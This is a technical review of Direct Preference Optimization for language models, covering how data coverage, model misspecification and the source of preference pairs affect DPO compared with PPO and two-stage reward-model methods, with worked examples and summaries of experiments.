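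Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the DPO loss does not determine the probabilities of responses outside the dataset. One can take any policy that minimizes the loss, multiply its probabilities for the responses in the dataset by a common factor that keeps their sum below 1, and spread the remaining probability over all other responses in any way. The new policy also minimizes the loss. If a prompt has several pairs with no response in common, each pair can have its own factor. Kim and colleagues warn that this is a problem when the pairs come from people, because the dataset may then omit responses that the reference policy writes often.

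### The three-response example

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives an extreme example of this freedom, with three responses and one preference pair, in which $y_1$ beats $y_2$. The reference policy never generates $y_3$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy with the minimum DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

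Let $a$ and $b$ be the trained model's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference margin is zero, so the relative margin is $\log a - \log b$ and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$$

This loss reaches its minimum of zero when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$ and any beta. The policy in the middle row therefore has a loss of zero, although labellers have judged none of the responses it gives nine times out of ten. PPO can't produce this policy, because the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and the reference probability of $y_3$ is zero.

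The theorem by Fisch and colleagues on pairs with no response in common shows that the same freedom exists in larger datasets.

Xu and colleagues prove that every policy PPO can reach by exactly maximizing a reward model that fits the pairs as well as possible also minimizes the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimize the DPO loss can't be reached this way. For the first part, they take a best-fitting reward function and derive its optimal policy. That policy's implicit reward differs from the reward function only by an amount that cancels within each pair, so its DPO loss equals the reward-model loss. No policy can have a lower DPO loss, because its implicit reward would then fit the pairs better than the best-fitting reward function. The three-response example proves the second part. The theorem shows only a limited advantage for PPO, since any PPO policy that exploits an error in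 the reward model is also among DPO's solutions.

The second part depends on the reference policy assigning a probability of exactly zero. A real language model has no zeros, so each DPO solution with finite implicit rewards is the optimal policy for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well. If the reference probability of $y_3$ were one in a million, PPO with a beta of 0.1 would also favour $y_3$ over $y_1$ by nine to one if the reward model scored $y_3$ about 1.5 higher than $y_1$. This agrees with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues proved under ideal conditions. For real models, the argument holds only if a reward model is less likely than DPO's implicit reward to score $y_3$ that high.

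### A stronger counterexample

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues object that earlier examples of this kind assume all labellers agree, which requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model. They also object that these examples allow DPO's learned reward to be arbitrarily wrong.

The infinite gap disappears when the dataset also contains the opposite label. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses a dataset with two labels, one for $y_1$ over $y_2$ and one for $y_2$ over $y_1$. With the reference policy from the table, the loss is lowest when $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for $y_1$, $y_2$ and the third response therefore give the same minimum loss as 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9.

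Song and colleagues go further and assume that DPO has learned the true, bounded reward $r^*$ almost perfectly on the reference policy's own responses:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta\big(\ell_\theta(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ is the trained policy's log-ratio and $Z(x)$ is the normalizing sum, both from the derivation of DPO. This is more than DPO could promise in practice, because preference labels determine only differences between rewards.

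The assumption is still not enough. Suppose the reference policy generates only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the optimal policy does too. If we start from the optimal policy and lower the learned reward of both responses by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, their probabilities are multiplied by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the remaining probability goes to $y_3$. With $\sqrt{\varepsilon} = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is 0.905, so $y_3$ receives 9.5 per cent of the probability. Because the reference policy never generates $y_3$, the KL divergence is infinite and the original objective is minus infinity for the new policy.

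The penalty is again infinite only because of the exact zero, and it would be finite in a real model. But even in a real model, a tiny error on covered responses still allows a large probability on an uncovered one.

### Global and local coverage

Song and colleagues turn the example into a comparison of guarantees. They assume that the pairs come from the reference policy, so coverage depends on how much more likely a response can become than it was under that policy. Global coverage requires one constant, $C_{\text{glo}}$, that works for every policy $\pi$ and every response:

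$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

If the pairs came from another source, the denominator would be that source's distribution. Local coverage requires the same kind of bound, with a constant $C_{\text{loc}}$, but only for policies within a chosen KL divergence of the reference policy.

The counterexample shows that DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. With global coverage, DPO's shortfall from the best possible score on the original objective is at most proportional to $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a method that trains a reward model and then optimizes against it with a KL penalty, the shortfall is at most proportional to $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's error. $C_{\text{loc}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be far smaller.

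The guarantee for DPO is almost useless for an unrestricted language model. The global constant must be at least one over the reference probability of the least likely response, because some policy always writes that response. If a 100-token response has a probability of one half for each token, the constant is at least about 10³⁰. Leaving out other constants, $\varepsilon$ would then have to be about 10⁻⁶² to bring the bound down to 0.1. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* adds that even with global coverage, DPO may fail to learn the right reward on covered responses if the model class is too limited.

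Both guarantees start from the same inequality, which bounds the shortfall by the average error in the learned reward differences between the optimal policy's responses and the trained policy's responses. But training controls the error only on the reference policy's responses, so the proof has to switch from one distribution to the other, which introduces the density ratio into the bound.

The proofs differ in what limits that ratio. When a policy maximizes a reward model's scores under the KL penalty, the bound given earlier limits its KL divergence from the reference policy to its gain in expected reward divided by beta. If the scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$, the divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$. With $R' = 1$ and a beta of 0.1, the policy stays within 20 nats of the reference policy, so coverage matters only for policies in that range. DPO's proof provides no similar limit.

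Song and colleagues attribute the difference partly to where each method applies the KL penalty. PPO computes it on the model's own samples, so the penalty rises as soon as the model begins to generate $y_3$. The DPO loss uses the reference policy only on the responses in the preference pairs, so it does not penalize a shift towards $y_3$.

Bounded rewards seem to be a more basic difference between DPO and the two-stage method than the KL penalty. An exact DPO solution is already the optimal policy for its own implicit reward with the KL penalty included, so the penalty alone can't explain why the methods differ. But developers routinely clip or normalize a reward model's scores, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and is never computed during training for responses outside the pairs. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the two-stage method would fail in the same way if its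 reward model gave $y_3$ an unlimited score. They also prove that DPO would have the stronger guarantee if it could exclude every policy more than $2R'/\beta$ from the reference policy. Adding a sampled KL penalty to DPO approximates this limit.

These are worst-case results. Only experiments that vary the source of the preference pairs can show how much poor coverage contributes to DPO's problems in practice.

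### Bounded rewards can still mislead

A limit on KL divergence still allows very large density ratios, as the earlier example with a ratio of a million showed. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which such ratios ruin a policy even though no reward exceeds 1. The numbers below are for a dataset of 100 pairs.

The reference policy writes a mediocre response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time. It writes each of two rare responses, P and Q, once in 200 times, and a worthless response the rest of the time. The learner is told that one of P and Q has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but not which. The chance that neither rare response appears in any pair is 13 per cent. Both possible reward functions then fit the labels equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

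Suppose it does, and beta is 0.1. The resulting policy produces the bad rare response 60 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 40 per cent, so its average reward is 0.20, below the reference policy's 0.255. The two-stage method would produce the same policy from the same wrong reward function. A larger beta would reduce the damage here, but Huang and colleagues prove that in a harder version of the problem, no choice of beta works well for DPO.

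The example also reproduces likelihood displacement. Every response in the dataset becomes less likely than under the reference policy, because the learner has extrapolated a high reward to a response outside the dataset.

### Where training moves the probability

The theorems prove that bad solutions exist, but not that gradient descent finds them. In Ma and colleagues' simplified model, where each response has its own logit, a DPO step raises the chosen response's logit by some small amount $\delta$ and lowers the rejected one's by the same amount. Kim and colleagues conclude from a similar model that responses outside the data keep their probabilities. That can't be quite right for a softmax, where all probabilities must sum to 1. The log-probability of every uncovered response changes by about

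$$\delta\,\big(\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big)$$

Uncovered responses gain probability when the policy margin is negative, which is common for pairs from a distant source. Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, the rejected one has 0.2, and uncovered responses share the remaining 0.8. If training with a beta of 0.1 continues until the relative margin is 22 nats, the gradient weight falls to 0.1. By then the rejected response has almost vanished and the chosen one is still negligible. The uncovered responses have practically all the probability, in the same proportions as before, so the model has learned to avoid the rejected response but not what to write instead.

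Outcomes can be much worse only if training on one response changes the probability of others, as it can in neural networks. Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single pair and found that the probabilities of most other responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one became noticeably more likely. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using only some of the possible pairs. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23, although it wasn't the best response. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

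In an experiment from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a small recurrent network generated sequences by choosing one of three actions at each step. Researchers fine-tuned it on the chosen sequence of a single preference pair, then applied DPO. Both sequences in the pair lost probability, and some sequences outside the pair gained a substantial amount. IPO had the same effect.

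Similar evidence comes from a small but real language model, Pythia-410M. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that when this model was trained on Anthropic's dataset, the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, while probability concentrated on outputs the model was already confident in.

### When extrapolation is right

A developer may also want a shift towards uncovered responses. Another example from Song and colleagues shows that DPO can promote good responses that don't appear in the preference pairs. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* claims that DPO can't promote good behaviour without sufficient coverage, however low the loss. That claim is too strong if coverage means that the good responses themselves must appear in the pairs.

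In this example, two features describe each response, and both the reward and the policy's logits are weighted sums of those features. The preference pairs contain only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The last column gives the optimal policy when beta is 1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.0001 |
| $y_2$ | (½, ½) | 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
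| $y_3$ | (0, 1) | 10 | 0.333 | 0.989 |

(The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make $y_1$ the best response and contradict its conclusion.)

With enough labels, DPO learns that the reward of $y_2$ is 4.5 higher than that of $y_1$. The features of $y_3$ equal twice those of $y_2$ minus those of $y_1$, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the reward of $y_3$ must be another 4.5 higher than that of $y_2$. DPO therefore finds the optimal policy. It makes both responses in the data less likely and moves nearly all the probability to $y_3$, the best response, although no labeller has seen it.

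The data do cover $y_3$ in a weaker sense, because its features can be reconstructed from those of $y_1$ and $y_2$. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) relies on this kind of feature-level coverage to bound how many labels offline and on-policy learning need.

Song and colleagues tested the idea with 100 responses, each described by 16 features. They generated 10,000 preference pairs from the first 50 responses and left the best response out of these pairs. Both DPO and an online method with a reward model made the best response more likely and the chosen responses less likely on average.

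The next version of the experiment had no features, so a label on one response carried no information about any other. It had 500 responses, half of them in the data. The average probability of the uncovered responses rose during training, even though their rewards were random. The cause is unclear. Plain gradient descent on separate logits couldn't produce this rise from a uniform starting policy. Each step leaves the sum of the covered logits unchanged, so spreading them apart can only increase the covered responses' total probability. The rise may have depended on the starting policy or the optimizer.

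### When shared features mislead

A small change to the linear example makes DPO fail. Suppose $y_1$ is a terse answer, $y_2$ is a fuller one and $y_3$ goes on for pages. People still prefer $y_2$ to $y_1$ by the same margin, but they find $y_3$ useless. The labels are the same as in the original example, so DPO reaches the same loss and the same policy, which gives $y_3$ a probability of 98.9 per cent. A reward model restricted to the same two features would make the same mistake.

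Length seems to mislead real models about responses that the preference data does not cover. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms" measured how well a response's length predicts its implicit reward, using summaries that trained Pythia models generated for new prompts. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models. The paper suggests that models with limited capacity extrapolate from simpler features. Correcting for length did not stop the models from getting worse as they moved further from the reference policy, so length can't be the only such feature.

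Extrapolation is likely to be right under two conditions. The features that distinguish an uncovered response from the covered ones must also vary within the pairs, and they must affect quality in the same way outside the data. The first condition fails in the example from Huang and colleagues, where no pair contains P or Q, and the second fails in the length example. Labeling the model's own responses could fix both problems, but adding labels to the same pairs would not fix either one.

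A developer can't tell which case applies from a fall in the chosen responses' probability. In the summarization experiments with Pythia, the win rate first improved as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined. Neither the DPO loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs reliably predicted the win rate.

Missing coverage therefore explains why DPO can fail to improve a model's outputs, but not why the model misranks pairs it was trained on, since the loss depends directly on those responses. In the three-response example, the model ranks its only training pair correctly.

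## Preferences that the model cannot represent

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the preferences. Such a model underfits in the strict sense, because even its best possible fit is wrong, so more labels and wider coverage do not help. DPO's derivation rules out misspecification by assuming that the policy can be any distribution over responses.

A policy class can express a reward function if some parameter setting gives an implicit reward equal to that function, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. A network with eight billion parameters can't express most reward functions over all the responses it could generate.

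### DPO as a projection

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* works out what DPO learns when its policies can't express the true reward. Take a pair that makes up a share $n$ of the data. Let $p^*$ be the true share of labellers who prefer the first response, and $p_\theta$ the share that the model's implicit rewards imply. The pair's expected contribution to the loss is

$$n\,\big[H(p^*) + \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p_\theta)\big]$$

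The entropy $H(p^*)$ comes from disagreement among labellers, and training can't change it. DPO therefore minimizes the sum of the KL terms, each weighted by how often its pair appears. Geometrically, it projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that its policies can represent.

If the model can represent the true reward, every KL term can reach zero at once, so the pair frequencies that weight those terms don't affect the solution. They still affect how many labels are needed to find it. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies one factor as connectivity, meaning how well chains of comparisons link the responses. If the model can't represent the true reward, fitting one pair better can mean fitting another worse, and the frequencies determine which pairs the model gets right.

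A larger model removes this dependence only if the preferences fit a single set of scores. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies policies that can give each response any score, with arbitrary preferences between responses. In this setting, DPO has exactly one optimum for each way of sampling the pairs, but that optimum can change with the sampling method. The earlier example with three 73 per cent preferences shows the same dependence.

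### Three responses and one parameter

The paper's main example has one prompt, three responses and a single trainable number $\theta$. Responses A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so it generates each response a third of the time and coverage is not a problem.

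Raising $\theta$ favours A at the expense of B, lowering it does the opposite, and C is always in the middle. The true order is B, A, C, which no value of $\theta$ produces. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is lowest where

$$2n_{AB}\big(\sigma(2\beta\theta) - 0.269\big) + n_{AC}\big(\sigma(\beta\theta) - 0.731\big) + n_{BC}\big(\sigma(\beta\theta) - 0.119\big) = 0$$

The three decimals are the true shares of labellers who prefer A to B, A to C and C to B. Only the comparisons of A with C pull $\theta$ upwards. The table uses a beta of 1, and its last row gives the exact optimum of the original objective.

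| Policy | $\theta$ | A | B | C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| DPO, A–C pairs ten times as common as each other kind | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| Two-stage method with a perfect reward model | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO makes the best response the most likely one when every pair is compared equally often. When most comparisons are between A and C, the best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls below that of the reference policy. The two cases differ only in how often each pair is compared, since the label distribution for each pair is the same. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not change either result.

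If the other two kinds of pair are equally common, the reversal happens once A–C pairs are more than about 3.65 times as common as either. This threshold doesn't depend on beta, which only changes how far the policy moves. At a beta of 0.1, the policy in the third row would have $\theta = 4$ and produce the best response 0.03 per cent of the time. IPO and DPOP, a version of DPO that penalizes lowering the chosen response's probability, also fail on this data, and both end with an average reward of 0.97.

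A perfect reward model prevents the fall in reward, because the best policy on the original objective never has a lower reward than the reference policy. But the two-stage policy still wrongly ranks C above A, because every policy that favours B does so.

Making the pairs equally common does not always solve the problem either. Suppose the reference policy has $\theta = 2$, so it produces A 87 per cent of the time, B 2 per cent and C 12 per cent. With equally common pairs, DPO again lowers $\theta$ by 0.43. B rises only to 3 per cent and C to 17 per cent, and the average reward falls from 0.90 to 0.87. The two-stage method would raise $\theta$ to about 2.7.

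DPO and RLHF lead to different policies when the model cannot represent the true reward, because the DPO loss averages over the dataset and the RLHF objective averages over the policy's own responses. A model that can represent the true reward satisfies both objectives. A more limited model trained on responses from another source may fit comparisons that hardly affect its own output, and as a result make errors on the responses it does write.

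### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the correction that the paper proposes, adds trainable numbers to the loss. It starts from an approximation of the two-stage method for large values of beta, where the policy stays close to the reference. In this approximation, the reward affects the final policy only through the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

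taken over prompts as well. Two reward functions with the same average lead to the same policy, so the difference between them is irrelevant to the two-stage method. DPO still tries to fit that difference. AuxDPO gives each response an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to absorb it:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,\ell_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Training adjusts the offsets together with the model, under the constraint that the average is zero when $\delta$ replaces $r$. Without this constraint, the offsets could fit all the labels and the policy would learn nothing.

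In the three-response example, the constraint requires A and B to have equal offsets. The true rewards then split into a part that the policy can express and a part for the offsets:

$$(1,\, 2,\, 0) = (-0.5,\, 0.5,\, 0) + (1.5,\, 1.5,\, 0)$$

Every pair now fits exactly, so the frequencies don't matter. With both datasets, AuxDPO reaches $\theta = -0.5$ and an average reward of 1.20. According to the paper, this preserves the correct ordering, but the policy gives C a probability of 0.30 and A only 0.19. $\theta$ also moves only half the distance to the two-stage optimum at −1.00, because a beta of 1 is too small for the approximation to be accurate.

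The language-model tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. Each model was trained either on part of the test dataset or on UltraFeedback, then scored on how often it gave the better of two responses the higher probability. AuxDPO was more accurate than DPO in all twelve comparisons. The gap was widest on RewardBench 2, a set of difficult preference pairs, after training on UltraFeedback. In that test, DPO changed accuracy relative to the starting models by +14, +14 and −8 per cent, in the order listed above, and AuxDPO changed it by +32, +43 and +18 per cent.

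Another test scored Llama 3.1 8B's answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option multiple-choice questions. Training on UltraFeedback raised accuracy from 25.4 to 27.1 per cent with DPO and to 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO. After training on MMLU-Pro itself, accuracy was 46.6 per cent with DPO and 52.0 per cent with AuxDPO. AuxDPO reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

AuxDPO's gains probably do not come from the mechanism in the theory. In an eight-billion-parameter model, the gradient for each response has eight billion entries, so the gradients for a few hundred thousand different responses are almost certainly linearly independent. If they are, only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint on the training data, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. The implementation for large models avoids this by enforcing the constraint loosely within each batch and rewarding non-zero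 offsets. The offsets may then act as slack that stops the model from fitting individual labels too closely, which could help even a model that can express the true reward.

A test with partly frozen models gives more direct evidence of misspecification. Some runs trained between a quarter and all of the network's blocks, and others trained only the last block or a small adapter inside it. Each setting had 20 random seeds. Accuracy generally rose with the number of trainable parameters, and AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO in the most restricted settings, as the theory predicts.

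### Limits on the reward model and on the policy

The two-stage method's reward model may also be unable to express the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* compares the two methods assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization, and evaluates each policy by the original objective under the true reward.

| Can the reward model express the true reward? | Can the policy class express the optimal policy? | Result |
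|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the optimal policy |
| Yes | No | The two-stage method finds the best available policy, and DPO can do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the optimal policy, and the two-stage method can do worse |
| No | No | The methods tie if both can express the same rewards; otherwise either can win |

The result in the second row follows because the two-stage method, once its reward model is exact, searches the available policies for the one with the highest value on the true objective. DPO searches the same policies for the one that best predicts the labels, which can be a different policy.

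The paper's example uses the same family of policies as the three-response example, but A, B and C have rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and all pairs are equally common. Comparisons of A with C push $\theta$ up, comparisons of B with C push it down equally hard, and labellers are evenly split between A and B. DPO therefore stays at the reference policy for every beta, and the model produces C a third of the time. At $\theta = 2$, it would produce C only 12 per cent of the time, and the average reward would rise from 0.67 to 0.88. With a beta of 0.1, the KL penalty for this policy is only 0.07, less than the gain in reward, so the two-stage method would move away from the reference. In a similar example, sampling new pairs from the current model doesn't help DPO.

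Restricting the reward model instead of the policy reverses the result. If the reward model must score C halfway between A and B, its best fit gives all three the same score, so the second stage returns the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum.

In the last row of the table, the reward model can express everything DPO can and more, but this doesn't guarantee a better policy. In one construction, the reward model overestimates the true reward gap, so a constrained policy optimized for its rewards moves too far.

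Developers can't easily tell which row applies to them. Reward models are often smaller than policies (OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model and a 175-billion-parameter policy), which suggests that the reward model is the weaker part. But the policy has to express the Q-function, which is more complicated than the reward function.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using a separate model as the true reward. The two-stage method did better when its reward model was exact and the first half of the policy's blocks were frozen. DPO did better when the policy was unrestricted and only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. Both results match the table, but the experiments used online DPO, which samples new pairs during training. If the true reward labelled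 those pairs, as the set-up suggests, DPO also had better labels than the two-stage method in the second test.

The paper also attributes DPO's win over PPO in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, since DPO also beat PPO when PPO had the true reward.

### Sparse rewards and limited data

Even when a model class is large enough to represent the preferences, learning them can take too many labels. The paper's result on sparse rewards concerns two-token responses, where $d$ features describe the first token and only $k$ of them affect its reward. A reward model can be fitted by searching for a solution with few non-zero weights. DPO's weights for the first token must also include the value of the tokens that might follow, which can depend on all $d$ features, so the weights are no longer sparse.

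With $n$ pairs, the reward model's average squared error in reward differences is at most of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$. In the worst case, DPO's is at least of order $d/n$. If $d$ is 10,000 and $k$ is 10, these bounds are 0.03 and 0.1 at 100,000 pairs, ignoring constants. At ten million pairs they are 0.003 and 0.001, so they no longer show that the reward model is more accurate. The advantage is therefore proved only for limited data, and the proof also assumes that both methods start with the right weights for the second token.

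The paper's experiment on this point used GPT-2 Large, trained on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs about safety or general quality. The separate reward model learned more from the smaller datasets than DPO's implicit reward did, although both fitted at least 85 per cent of their training pairs.

### How far the results extend to large networks

The three-response example is exact at every beta, but the general analysis and AuxDPO treat the implicit reward as a linear function of the parameters. The proof shows that the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\beta$ once beta is large enough, but it doesn't give a threshold. Developers commonly use a beta of 0.1 or less, and their models can move tens of nats from the reference policy. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that suitable regularization can keep fine-tuning nearly linear, but that doesn't establish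 that ordinary DPO stays nearly linear.

Limited capacity is also an unlikely reason for a large model to misrank its training pairs, because the model has far more parameters than its dataset has pairs. In Chen and colleagues' Pythia run, longer training corrected many of the wrong rankings, so the network could represent the correct ones and those errors came from how training proceeded. Limited capacity is a more plausible reason when developers train only a small adapter.

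The dependence on pair frequencies probably holds beyond the cases the exact theory covers. A typical preference dataset compares each response with only one other, so no single pair is ten times as common as another. But some kinds of comparison, such as long answers against short ones or one model's style against another's, can be ten times as common as others. If a network shares parameters between responses and training stops early, it may fit the common kinds better by fitting the rare ones worse. Neither paper tests this by changing the mix of comparisons in a large model's training data.

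## Experiments on where the preference data comes from

Moving the model and the preference data closer together often improves DPO, as we would expect if distance from the reference policy harms it. But in several experiments, pairs from another model worked as well as the model's own responses, or better. Most of the models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the effect sizes may not carry over.

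### Moving the reference policy closer to the data

In two experiments, Xu and colleagues changed the reference policy but kept the task the same. The first used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The chosen response was the more helpful one if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. The distant reference policy was a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. The closer one was that same model fine-tuned further on SafeRLHF's safe responses.

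The second experiment used Code Llama 13B, also from 2023, and the programming problems in APPS. A problem counted as solved if at least one of five programs passed its tests. The pretrained model served as the distant reference policy, and a fine-tuned version served as the closer one.

| Test | Reference policy | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Distant | 55.4% | 99.5% |
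| SafeRLHF, safe responses | Closer | 71.8% | 99.6% |
| APPS, problems solved | Distant | 0.24% | 13.8% |
| APPS, problems solved | Closer | 12.8% | 15.1% |

DPO is more sensitive to the change than PPO. But training also starts from the reference policy, so each swap gives DPO a starting point that is better as well as closer to the data. On SafeRLHF, the model that appears to be the closer reference gave safe responses 52.1 per cent of the time before DPO, compared with 41.6 per cent for the distant one, so more than half of the 16-point difference existed before DPO began.

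The helpfulness scores are better evidence that distance matters. DPO lowered the score from −2.62 to −4.19 with the distant reference policy, but raised it from −2.12 to −1.62 with the closer one.

On APPS, DPO's score comes almost entirely from the model it started with. The fine-tuned model's average score, weighted by the number of problems at each of three difficulty levels, was about 12.7 per cent before any preference training. DPO scored 12.8 per cent, and separate runs with three values of beta scored between 12.0 and 12.6 per cent. The pretrained model solved about 8.5 per cent of the problems when its prompt included a few examples, so DPO seems to have badly damaged it. A closer reference policy prevented that damage but didn't make DPO useful on this task. PPO also had an advantage unrelated to distance, because it received a test result for every new program it wrote.

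The choice of pairs affected safety more than the reference swap did. Some SafeRLHF pairs contain two unsafe responses, so DPO learns to favour an unsafe response over a worse one. Removing these pairs raised DPO's safety rate from 71.8 to 80.8 per cent, and also removing pairs with two safe responses raised it to 95.8 per cent. PPO's safety rate, which was near-perfect on the full dataset, fell to 92.6 per cent after the first filter and 94.9 per cent after both. With both filters, PPO often refused to answer, and its helpfulness fell to −8.04, compared with −2.86 for DPO.

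PPO and DPO both improved less over the fine-tuned model when Xu and colleagues trained on only one part of Anthropic's dialogue dataset. PPO's gain, as scored by a separate reward model, fell from 0.186 to 0.070, and DPO's fell from 0.083 to 0.012.

### How far away the high rewards are

Distance from the data may matter less if the model already tends to write the best responses. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues tested this idea in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024), using three tasks in which the true reward depended only on response length.

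- In the first task, shorter was better, so the highest rewards went to responses that the reference policy rarely wrote.
- In the second, the best length was the average length in the data, which the reference policy already favoured.
- In the third, shorter was again better, but the researchers cut 95 per cent of the responses in the data to short random lengths. The pairs were then far from the reference policy but close to the target.

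The experiments compared ordinary DPO with an on-policy version, which samples several responses from the current model, ranks them with a reward model and trains on the resulting pairs. The on-policy version learned faster and ended with a better policy in the first and third tasks. In the second, all the methods did about equally well.

The third task also shows that distant data can be useful. The reference policy rarely wrote anything like the responses in the pairs, but the preferences favoured responses with higher reward, and ordinary DPO shortened the responses much more effectively than supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

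Most of the study's other experiments used reinforcement learning, so they are only indirect evidence about DPO. Tajwar and colleagues varied how many samples PPO collected before updating the model. With larger batches, more of the updates used out-of-date samples, which slowed learning when high rewards were far from the reference policy but made little difference when they were close. Out-of-date samples also slowed learning for two other reinforcement learning methods, tested on AlpacaFarm with Pythia 1.4B, a small model from 2023.

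One comparison of ordinary DPO runs goes against the idea that distant data cause likelihood displacement. When Pythia 1.4B trained on pairs of its own responses to AlpacaFarm prompts, both the chosen and rejected responses became less likely. When Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, only the rejected responses did, and the chosen ones became more likely. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the larger model and to the greater difference between the two responses in each pair, such as one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Because both the model and the dataset changed, the comparison can't separate their effects.

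### Why a fixed dataset falls behind

Compared with training on a fixed dataset, on-policy training uses more varied and often better responses, and its labels usually come from a separate scorer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tried to find out which of these differences matters. They used the IPO loss, which gives the relative margin a finite target, so their results may not apply to DPO in every detail.

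The models were T5 networks, an older design, mostly with 770 million parameters. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judgement, both to label the pairs in four public datasets and to evaluate the trained policies. The offline runs trained on these pairs. The on-policy runs sampled new pairs from the current model, and a smaller preference model, trained on the same labelled pairs, chose the winner. Both approaches therefore relied on the same labels from the larger preference model.

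At the same KL divergence from the reference policy, the on-policy runs generally won more comparisons, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The lead was large for summaries and helpful dialogue, and smaller for harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare models. Tang and colleagues tuned the settings of the offline runs but not the on-policy runs, which makes the lead more convincing.

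In this experiment, the preference data started close to the reference policy, which had been trained with supervised fine-tuning on all the responses in the pairs. The comparison therefore mainly measures the effect of mismatch that grows as the model moves away from a fixed dataset.

The researchers saved every pair from an on-policy run and reused them as a fixed dataset. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the on-policy run. Training on them in random order was hardly better than training on the original offline data, except on Chatbot Arena. Both orders used the same responses and labels, so coverage alone can't explain the gap. A pair seems to be most useful at the stage of training when the model would write those responses itself. A little shuffling did no harm, so the match doesn't need to be exact.

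Random order also puts some of the poor early responses at the end of training, which could do harm. To check this, Tang and colleagues generated both responses in every pair with the final on-policy model, which wins far more comparisons than the starting model. Offline training on these much better responses produced a model barely better than the starting model. Two good responses from the same model may be hard to tell apart, but pairing an early on-policy response with a late one to increase the contrast did no better.

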